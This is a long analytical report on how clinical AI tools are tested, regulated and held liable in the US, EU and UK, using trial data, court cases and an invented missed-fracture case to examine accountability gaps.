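The figure of three is probably too low. The search could easily miss a trial that independent researchers began after clearance, because its number would not appear in the FDA's summary. None of the 34 trials is listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so the count evidently leaves out Sweden's MASAI trial, although the FDA has cleared the mammography software it tested. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found 49 devices with prospectively collected data in a set only half as large. (The 34 trials are also not all prospective, as the paper's abstract says they are. Its own table classifies four as retrospective.)

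But even if the true number were ten times as high, only about 2% of the devices would have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare them with devices without AI, so they can't say whether AI devices are less likely to have been tested this way.

Some of these products don't need an outcome trial. If software outlines the liver on a scan and a technician corrects the outline, a hospital mainly needs to know that the outlines are good and that correcting them saves time. A system that changes who receives treatment needs stronger evidence.

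### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

An accurate finding helps a patient only if it changes their care in time, the treatment works, and the benefit outweighs the harm from false alarms and unnecessary treatment. MASAI is useful because it followed women beyond the screening result. AI support raised sensitivity, as the first section described.

An earlier report from the trial, by Hernström and colleagues (2025), gives the number of cancers found at screening. The number found between screening rounds can be calculated from the rates published in 2026.

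| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers surfacing before the next round | about 82 | about 93 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding some of them early may spare women harsher treatment, but others might never have caused trouble, and treating those does only harm. In a study that measured only accuracy, all 76 would have counted as successes.

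The trial established one benefit beyond reasonable doubt, a 44% reduction in readings by radiologists. It was not designed to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take a larger trial and many more years.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to gather evidence in three stages. Before clearance, developers would test the device on varied stored data. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study with at least 500 patients. After clearance, they would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. The order makes sense, but the numbers are too small. A trial with 2,000 patients in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%. Few alerts could save a third of the patients who would otherwise die, so many of these trials would be inconclusive, and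 their results for separate patient groups would be even less conclusive. The paper justifies the figure of 500 on the grounds that most existing trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough.

### Software that the FDA does not review

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explain the test. The software has to meet four conditions:

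1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

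Software that reads medical images always fails the first condition, so the hip detector would need FDA authorisation before an American hospital could buy it. A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third. The disputed cases are tools that compute scores or recommendations from the patient's record.

The FDA interpreted the conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance. According to Covington, critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the agency had added requirements that weren't in the law. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. Under the old guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's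 *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that companies can sell more products without FDA review.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comments, which is unusual for a change of this size. A day later, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026).

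The fourth condition makes the clinician's judgment the main safeguard for exempt software, but there is reason to doubt that this is enough. Doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues could override a risk score that underrated Black patients' needs, yet they barely corrected it. A doctor can review the reasons for one patient's score, but a fault like that shows up only when someone compares thousands of patients.

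### What record-software vendors must disclose

Many hospitals get their risk scores, such as Epic's sepsis alert, from the company that supplies their record software. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data used to train it, how the developer validated it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026)). People in the industry call this information a model card.

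The requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule, HTI-5, that eliminates the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Under the official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. Publication was scheduled for 28 October, which makes the effective date 27 December, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

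According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency proposed dropping the model cards because nobody had demonstrated their clinical usefulness and because the change fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. But an auditor needs the information in these cards before testing begins, even though few doctors probably opened one during a ward round. A hospital can still demand the information in its contract. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small hospital has little bargaining power.

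### What hospitals must do, and what they do

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals, other providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools (Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The regulation still contained these duties in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

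The duty to search for risky tools misses some of the worst cases because it depends on the tools' inputs. The cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race, so a hospital searching for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The same search would miss chest X-ray models, which take only an image but can often infer a patient's race from it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to these tools, but a hospital would have to compare results between groups to know that it was breaking the ban, which the rule doesn't explicitly require.

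Many hospitals test their models anyway. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

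ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey has higher figures. 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after it went into use. Some of this increase is probably real, but the two analyses may not have counted the same things. Both also rely on self-reports, so a hospital can answer "yes" whether it compared one AUC with the vendor's or did a full audit with hundreds of reviewed cases.

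Independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI, as well as less likely to test it. In 2024, 37% of them used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. In the 2023 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models had models from the vendor of their record software. The end of the model cards will therefore most affect hospitals that depend on a vendor's model and have no staff to test it.

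### Later deadlines in Europe

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check devices. The developer must supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Developers will have to use test data that adequately represent the people and places a system is meant for, and state the system's accuracy. Hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. These requirements are closer to the audits described in earlier sections than anything in U.S. federal law is.

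The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)), postponed them. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* confirms that the second date includes medical devices. The requirements for these devices may still be reduced, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where device law already has similar requirements.

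### Britain's plan to share the duty

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare in 2025. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's proposals. A new AI device would first receive a limited authorisation, and hospitals would use it under close supervision until it had been shown to perform well. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use. The public could look up safety information about each device, including adverse incidents, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

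The Commission also wants contracts to state which risk controls are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the hospital's, so that frontline staff aren't left with all of them. Many manufacturers place their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and the Commission is worried that the regulator therefore knows little about those products' risks (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). AI scribes that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician to review fall outside device law.

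On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)). Accepting them does not change the law. DAC Beachcroft found that the main legislation already under way, the draft device regulations, left the software provisions as they were, presumably to wait for the Commission.

Those regulations could repeat the weakness of the American system by letting software cleared in the United States reach British patients without a prospective trial in either country. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* describes a scheme that would give devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia an easier route into the British market. According to Reed Smith, devices cleared through 510(k), which relies on comparison with an older product, are expected to qualify from 2027. The Commission's supervised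 first stage would help only if it also applied to these devices.

### Who is best placed to audit

The groups that could test clinical AI, whether or not the law requires them to, differ in their expertise, access to information, independence and funding.

| Auditor | Skill | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, knows less about the ward | Everything except the hospital's daily data | Low | Shared across all customers |
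| Hospital | Knows the patients, may lack data scientists | Its own patients and the system's output | Moderate, since it chose the product | High for a small hospital |
| Professional body | Strong on clinical questions | None of its own | Good | Low, because members do the testing |
| Accreditor | Strong on procedures, weaker on models | The hospital's documents and staff | Moderate, since hospitals pay it | Fees and staff time |
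| Commercial laboratory | Strong on technical testing | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays | Shared if many hospitals use the result |
| Academic group | Often strong on both medicine and statistics | By invitation, or through its own hospital | Good, unless it built the system or the developer funds it | Grants, and slow publication |
| Patients | Know what happened to them | Their own records | High | Low, but limited to single cases |

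Access and independence are hard to combine. Developers and their colleagues can see everything, as in the Adelaide audit, but they have reasons to be lenient. Outsiders depend on developers' cooperation, and most of the companies invited to the two comparisons of retinal screening software did not take part. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alert didn't need an invitation because their own hospitals ran the software. A university hospital that studies a system it has bought may therefore be the best auditor available, but most hospitals don't have a research department.

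Patients can catch some errors that staff miss, even though they can't calculate a system's sensitivity. For example, if an AI scribe's note of a telephone call records that a clinician examined the patient's rash, a patient who reads the note will immediately know that this is wrong.

A professional body can set expectations for a whole specialty without waiting for legislation. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has done this with a standard on auditing the AI that radiology practices use. Such a standard gives radiologists grounds to ask a reluctant employer for time and data, but not access to the developer's model, and each practice still has to do the testing.

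In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance asks hospitals to set up oversight of AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, and report safety events confidentially. A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. It recognises organisations that can demonstrate good data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and staff training (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Certification could get many hospitals to start monitoring. But it covers a hospital's procedures, so it doesn't establish that a particular tool, such as a sepsis alert, works there.

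### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In 2024, Shah and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* that the United States build a national network of assurance laboratories. Each would test models on data from many hospitals and publish the results, so small hospitals that can't do this testing themselves could rely on the laboratories. The Coalition for Health AI adopted the idea and began planning how to certify laboratories.

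The strongest objection was that the laboratories might not be independent. Technology companies belong to the coalition, and the obvious hosts for laboratories are large academic hospitals, some of which develop and sell AI themselves and could end up judging their competitors. Republican members of Congress raised such conflicts of interest in 2024, and in 2025 the health department's new leadership distanced itself from the coalition. A strict laboratory will also lose business if developers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. Funding the laboratories through a levy on all developers, and assigning each developer a laboratory, would reduce this pressure.

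Other critics doubt that a central test can provide enough information. Longhurst and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* (2024) for centres that study how AI works in actual care, since laboratory tests on stored data can't show what staff do with an alert. A hospital also can't determine which threshold to use from a central test.

Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina signed both the laboratory proposal and the paper that called for replacing external validation with recurring local validation. The two proposals are compatible as long as hospitals still run their own tests, so this part of the dispute is smaller than it looks. A laboratory could also lend small hospitals the staff and software for local testing, which might help them more than a national score would.

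### Does heavier testing delay useful tools?

One argument against stricter rules is that patients would wait longer for systems that could help them. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the January 2026 guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger report. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, concede that software can be obsolete by the time a trial ends. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026. Judging by the trial's figures, a programme that screens a million women a year would have found about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening each year if it had waited for that result. Some of the women with those cancers would have lost the chance of earlier treatment. Start-ups may also be unable to afford trials, so heavy requirements favour large companies.

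These are good reasons not to demand an outcome trial before every clearance, but much weaker reasons not to require cheaper checks. The silent trials in Toronto and London exposed serious faults before any doctor acted on the software's output. Dropping model cards does not bring any tool to patients sooner, except perhaps by saving the vendor some paperwork. ONC's projected saving of about $1.5 billion is for all of HTI-5, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

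Patients can also have access to a system while it is being tested. Sweden ran the MASAI trial within its ordinary screening programme, so about 53,000 women had AI-supported screening while researchers were still collecting evidence. Penda Health gave its tool to half of its clinicians and compared them with the rest. A hospital that can't introduce a system everywhere at once could choose the first wards at random at little extra cost.

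Weak rules can slow adoption too. In a British call for evidence with 761 responses, 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). They chose to respond, so they may not be typical. But the president of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted by the MHRA, also blamed gaps in regulation for AI not yet fulfilling its potential. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) calls regulation versus innovation a false choice, because much of the innovation depends on institutions that people trust.

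The Commission's learner stage is meant to provide both early access and evidence, but it would disadvantage smaller hospitals. New systems would go first to providers that can show they are ready to supervise them, so most of the evidence would come from large, well-staffed hospitals. A small hospital would still have to find out whether the threshold suited its own patients.

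## Who answers when a clinical AI system harms a patient

A hospital that never tests a system's threshold may learn that the threshold is wrong only after a patient has been hurt. The duties to explain what happened and to pay compensation often fall to different people, and sometimes nobody fulfils either one.

### Accountability, blame and payment

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. In a hospital, the radiology department might be the actor and the safety committee the forum. If the committee never sees how the software performs, or can't order the department to stop using it, there is little accountability.

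Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone or accept another legal penalty. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened. A person or company can have one without the others. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that was nobody's fault. A surgeon whose patient dies despite faultless care may have to explain the death at a review, but deserves no blame and owes no money. A technician who notices that the software keeps missing fractures and stays silent deserves blame but may never face a lawsuit.

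Raji and colleagues address a narrow accountability gap between a company's declared principles and what its engineers do. They cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published AI principles, and critics who found such principles vague and hard to enforce. In their internal audits, the engineers answer to the company's own management.

The accountability gap in health care is wider, and exists when no party is required to find a system's failures, explain them and bear the consequences. A developer could follow all its principles and still leave this gap open. For example, it could advise hospitals to test the threshold when no hospital is required to do so.

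### One missed fracture

In this invented case, a developer sells a hip fracture detector that the FDA has cleared. Its sensitivity was 95% at the hospital where the developer set the threshold. Another hospital installs it without testing the threshold, and its sensitivity there is only 75%, as it was at Stanford. An emergency doctor there examines a 78-year-old woman who has fallen. The doctor is unsure about the X-ray, sees that the software reports no fracture, and sends her home. A week later the broken ends have moved apart, and she needs a hip replacement instead of a few screws.

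| | Knew the threshold was wrong here? | Could have known? | Could have changed the outcome? | Would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes, with the hospital's X-rays | Yes, by requiring a local test before activation | Only if the patient proves a defect or negligence |
| Hospital | No | Yes, from its own archive | Yes, by testing the detector or not using it | Probably, if the doctor or the hospital was negligent |
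| Doctor | No | Hardly | Yes, by ordering another scan | Usually through an employer or insurer |
| Regulator | No | Only by demanding data from more hospitals | Perhaps, by attaching conditions to the clearance | Almost certainly not |

The hospital could most easily have discovered that the detector missed more fractures than advertised. If it had run the detector on 100 old X-rays with known fractures, the software would have found about 75. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 65% to 83%, would have ruled out the advertised detection rate of 95%. The doctor had no comparable way to find out. A doctor who sees 50 suspected hip fractures a year, 14% of them real, treats seven patients with a fracture. The software would miss about two of them, and the doctor might never hear what happened to either patient.

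But the hospital may have been unable to fix the problem alone. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer can modify the system, while its users can only reduce the risk by changing how they use it. The developer could have corrected the threshold but didn't have the hospital's X-rays. If the hospital is in the United States, no general federal rule required it to run the test that would have given the developer results from those X-rays.

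A patient harmed by a clinical AI system may receive no compensation. A court could find that the doctor acted as other reasonable doctors would, that nobody had proved a defect in the software, and that the hospital had no duty to check a product regulators had cleared.

Even with proof of a fault, she would usually have to show that it more likely than not caused her injury. Let *m* be the share of fractures that the software misses and *m*<sub>0</sub> the share it would miss with a suitable threshold. The probability that a particular miss is due to the wrong threshold is then

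$$\frac{m - m_0}{m}$$

With the Stanford figures, this is (25 − 2.6)/25, or 90%, so the patient could make her case if she also showed that the doctor would have acted on a positive result. Now suppose sensitivity had slipped only from 95% to 91%. The probability is (9 − 5)/9, or 44%, which is too low for any single patient to win. Yet among 1,000 patients with a fracture, the software would miss 40 more than it should. (Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, which would help here.)

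### Do learning machines leave nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a responsibility gap. People usually hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person understood and controlled it well enough. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and its developer can't fully predict what it will do, especially if it continues to learn in use. According to Matthias, it would be unjust to blame the developer or the operator for something neither could control.

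The argument doesn't fit the invented case well. The developer could have predicted that a threshold might fail at a new hospital, though not that the detector would misread this woman's X-ray. A test on 100 X-rays would have revealed the problem. People often deserve blame for taking a risk they could have checked, even if they couldn't foresee the particular accident. The detector also doesn't learn after installation, so the developer can't blame the failure on later learning.

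Matthias's argument is stronger for the obvious fracture that the Adelaide detector missed, because a careful test could easily have included no such case. If an error like that injured a patient, perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

Somebody could still have a duty to investigate the error, explain it and pay compensation. Raji and colleagues write that algorithms can't be accountable, because they are neither moral nor legal agents, but that the organisations behind them can. On this view, the gap is an organisational failure, and laws and contracts can close it by assigning duties in advance. That seems right for accountability and liability. Assigning duties doesn't guarantee that someone will be to blame, but patients can get an explanation or compensation even when nobody is.

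Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for safety, but without a clear division of work, each may assume the other has done the testing. One of the researchers, Xiaoxuan Liu, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that health staff could use an audit's results to withdraw a system completely. Someone at the hospital would need the authority to do this.

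### Doctors as liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to medicine.

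An injured patient in England would probably sue over the doctor's conduct, because proving that a doctor was negligent takes less evidence than finding a defect in opaque software. The hospital, as employer, is liable for the doctor's negligence, so the patient can expect to be paid, but only if the court finds the doctor at fault. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 law, but would have to prove that the developer was liable too. The developer's contract may also exclude such claims. *Accidental injustice* concludes that English and Welsh law would probably make clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects.

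English courts judge a doctor by the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of professionals would have done the same (Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*). Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, fears that patients could accuse doctors of negligence for rejecting a correct AI output, and that doctors could also be held responsible for the result if they follow a wrong one (Mondaq's *Doctors, Bots and the Buck*).

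There is still good reason to keep doctors answerable for their judgement. They can examine and talk to the patient, which the detector can't. If the woman in the invented case could not put weight on her leg, the doctor should have ordered another scan whatever the software reported. Doctors would also have less reason to question software if they never had to answer for following it.

The two positions are compatible if people answer for what they could reasonably have known. The doctor would answer for the examination and the decision to send the woman home, and the hospital for the untested threshold. Lawton and colleagues note that patients can already sue an English hospital for its own failures, such as poor staff training. An untested threshold would be a natural basis for such a claim, though the claim against the doctor would still be easier to prove.

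Lawton and colleagues also worry about how blame affects doctors. Some develop depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient, and they may find it harder to recover if nobody can explain the software's error. They suggest that AI could show the likely results of each treatment instead of recommending one, which would give the doctor a more meaningful decision. This might work for choosing a diabetes drug, but it would help less in the hip patient's case, because a falsely low probability of fracture could mislead the doctor as much as "no fracture" did.

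### What American courts have decided

Court decisions on medical AI are rare. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) most resembles the invented case. Heart-screening software gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians accepted it, and the patient died weeks later. The physicians were accused of failing to scrutinise the result, and the court let that claim go to trial. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software's licence gave physicians the final decision and partly because the developer was not a health care provider under state law.

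Patients do better in court when they can point to a specific flaw. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court let stand a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. A flaw in a neural network is much harder to find, and most states also expect the patient to show that a safer design was available. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024), quoted in JD Supra's *Leveraging Risk Management Frameworks*, observes that patients can propose better training data or validation, but that the idea of an alternative design is hard to apply to AI. An audit could provide the missing evidence. In the invented case, a lower threshold would be a safer alternative that needed no new model, although the developer could reply that it caused more false alarms.

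Developers may also argue preemption, the defence that federal approval of a device blocks injury claims under state law. It should protect few AI products, because almost all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, and the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The Court later applied preemption in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but to a device with premarket approval.

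Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. One court, in a case outside medicine, dismissed design defect claims because it held that algorithms are not products. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. That ruling was preliminary and concerned a consumer product, so its importance for hospital software is uncertain.

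### Contracts that move the risk

Hospitals and developers can agree by contract on who pays for a lawsuit. Mello and Guha recommend that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor deployment. The invented case would probably cause a dispute under such a clause, because the hospital could call the missed fracture an output error and the developer could call the untested threshold poor deployment. A better contract would specify who tests the threshold, on how many cases, and what sensitivity it must reach.

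Mello and Guha believe hospitals can get good contract terms because many developers compete for their business and patient data. A small hospital that uses whatever model its record-software vendor supplies is less likely to get them. *Sampson* shows that contract terms can also affect the patient, who has no part in negotiating them.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European patients should soon find it easier to claim against developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

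If the woman's fracture had been missed in a country that had adopted these rules, she would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed fracture would not prove a defect, because every detector misses some fractures.

Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results from other hospitals. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes that the product is defective. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

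The doctor's mistake would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, and a licence could not exclude it. A warning in the manual to test the threshold might not protect the developer either, since under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Developers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce. According to the preamble, which addresses Matthias's problem directly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

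A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Retraining a model might count as substantial modification, and so might changing its threshold if that altered the risk to patients. This rule could discourage hospitals from making the repair that the Adelaide detector needed at Stanford, so a hospital should get the developer's consent before making such a change.

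The directive leaves several gaps. It covers only products first sold or used after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so a detector sold last year generally stays under the older rules. Discrimination alone gives no right to compensation, so patients can't claim merely because a system is less accurate for their group. A patient who sues a hospital for not testing a product still depends on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

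Many countries are also late. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary as finished and 13 countries as having made no significant progress. Several more had published bills by August, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), which its publisher has since updated. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

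The national versions differ too. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so patients there would need to show only that their case is difficult to prove. Finland also plans to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

### A settlement over advertised accuracy

Authorities can sometimes act without waiting for an injured patient to sue. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time, according to the attorney general's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*.

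Pieces Technologies had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The company paid nothing under the settlement, which ends automatically after five years (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*).

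A hospital could have questioned the figures before buying. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no such error. Kelley Drye suggests that buyers draw questions for other vendors from the settlement's list of prohibited practices.

The case concerned advertising, so it did not establish whether the software had harmed anyone. This kind of enforcement can punish a company for publishing a false accuracy figure, but a company that publishes no figures has little to fear from it.

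### Why a hospital might prefer not to look

The knowledge an audit produces can be expensive. In another invented example, a hospital that treats 140 hip fractures a year has used the detector for one year. Because the threshold is wrong, the detector has missed 28 more fractures than it should have. The hospital now has to decide whether to audit the detector.

| | Audit now and fix the threshold | Don't audit for another five years |
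|---|---|---|
| Successful claims from the past year | 10 | 1 |
| Successful claims from the next five years | 0 | 5 |
| Cost at $100,000 a claim | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Additional fractures missed in the next five years | 0 | 140 |

The audit costs more because the hospital has to tell past patients what it found, and more of them then sue successfully. Patients who never learn of the fault seldom make a claim. If the hospital considered only these costs, it would save $400,000 by skipping the audit, and the software would miss another 140 fractures.

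Hospitals have more reason to test their AI systems if courts treat the failure to test as negligence in itself. Negligence law generally considers what a hospital should have known as well as what it did know. Most American hospitals with predictive AI already report testing its accuracy. As local testing becomes normal practice, a hospital that skips it will have a harder time defending that choice. A hospital is in the worst position if it finds a fault, records it and keeps using the system anyway, because the audit report is then proof that it knew.

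The European directive largely prevents developers from using their own ignorance of a defect as a defence. A developer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, except in countries that reject this defence. But developers still have a reason not to record bad results, because a court can order them to hand over those records.

Ordinary legal advice can also mislead hospitals about which systems to monitor most closely. Mello and Guha recommend basing how closely a hospital monitors a system on how likely it is to make errors, whether someone would catch them, how much harm they could do and how likely injured patients are to win compensation. The first three resemble the factors in the risk priority number that auditors use. The fourth protects the hospital's budget but would reduce monitoring where patients have the most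 trouble proving their case.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Would it help find faults? | Who would have to explain them? | Would patients get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Yes | The hospital, to a confidential body | No |
| Public audit register | Yes, at other hospitals too | Developers and hospitals, to the public | Only by providing evidence for claims |
| Mandatory disclosure | Only if someone has tested | Developers, to buyers or courts | Only by providing evidence for claims |
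| No-fault compensation | Only if the fund investigates causes | Perhaps nobody | Yes |
| Named responsible clinician | Yes, with enough time and data | The clinician, to the hospital | No |

Protected reporting addresses the fear of lawsuits most directly. A 2005 US law already keeps many safety analyses confidential when hospitals send them to approved patient safety organisations. But an injured patient might then be unable to use the audit that explains her injury. A reasonable compromise would protect staff discussions of what went wrong but not the system's measured sensitivity or the patient's own records.

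A public register of audit results would let other hospitals benefit from an audit. In the American comparison of retinal screening software, the researchers had to keep the worst algorithm anonymous. A register that named products would have warned the hospitals that used it. The register would probably have to be compulsory, because companies with poor results have little reason to volunteer them. It could also mislead, since a product tested on easy cases would look better than one tested on hard ones.

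Mello and Guha favour requiring developers to disclose how they train their models and what tasks the models are for. Disclosure in court comes only after someone has been hurt, but this requirement would help a hospital choose a product and plan its tests beforehand. It would not show whether the model's threshold worked at that hospital.

No-fault compensation would help the hip patient most. New Zealand already pays for many treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove negligence. *Accidental injustice* calls for reform that considers risk pooling, and Lawton and colleagues describe a proposed insurance pool that would share the cost between clinicians and developers. A fund could also pay the patients in the 44% example, none of whom could prove that the threshold had caused their injury. But raising a hospital's contribution after each reported fault would again reward hospitals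 for not looking for faults. The fund could instead charge less to hospitals and developers that test regularly and publish the results.

A named clinician gives staff and patients someone to ask. NHS standards in England already require developers and hospitals to appoint clinical safety officers for health software. An officer could have insisted on testing the detector's threshold. But an officer without access to the data or the power to switch the software off is another liability sink.
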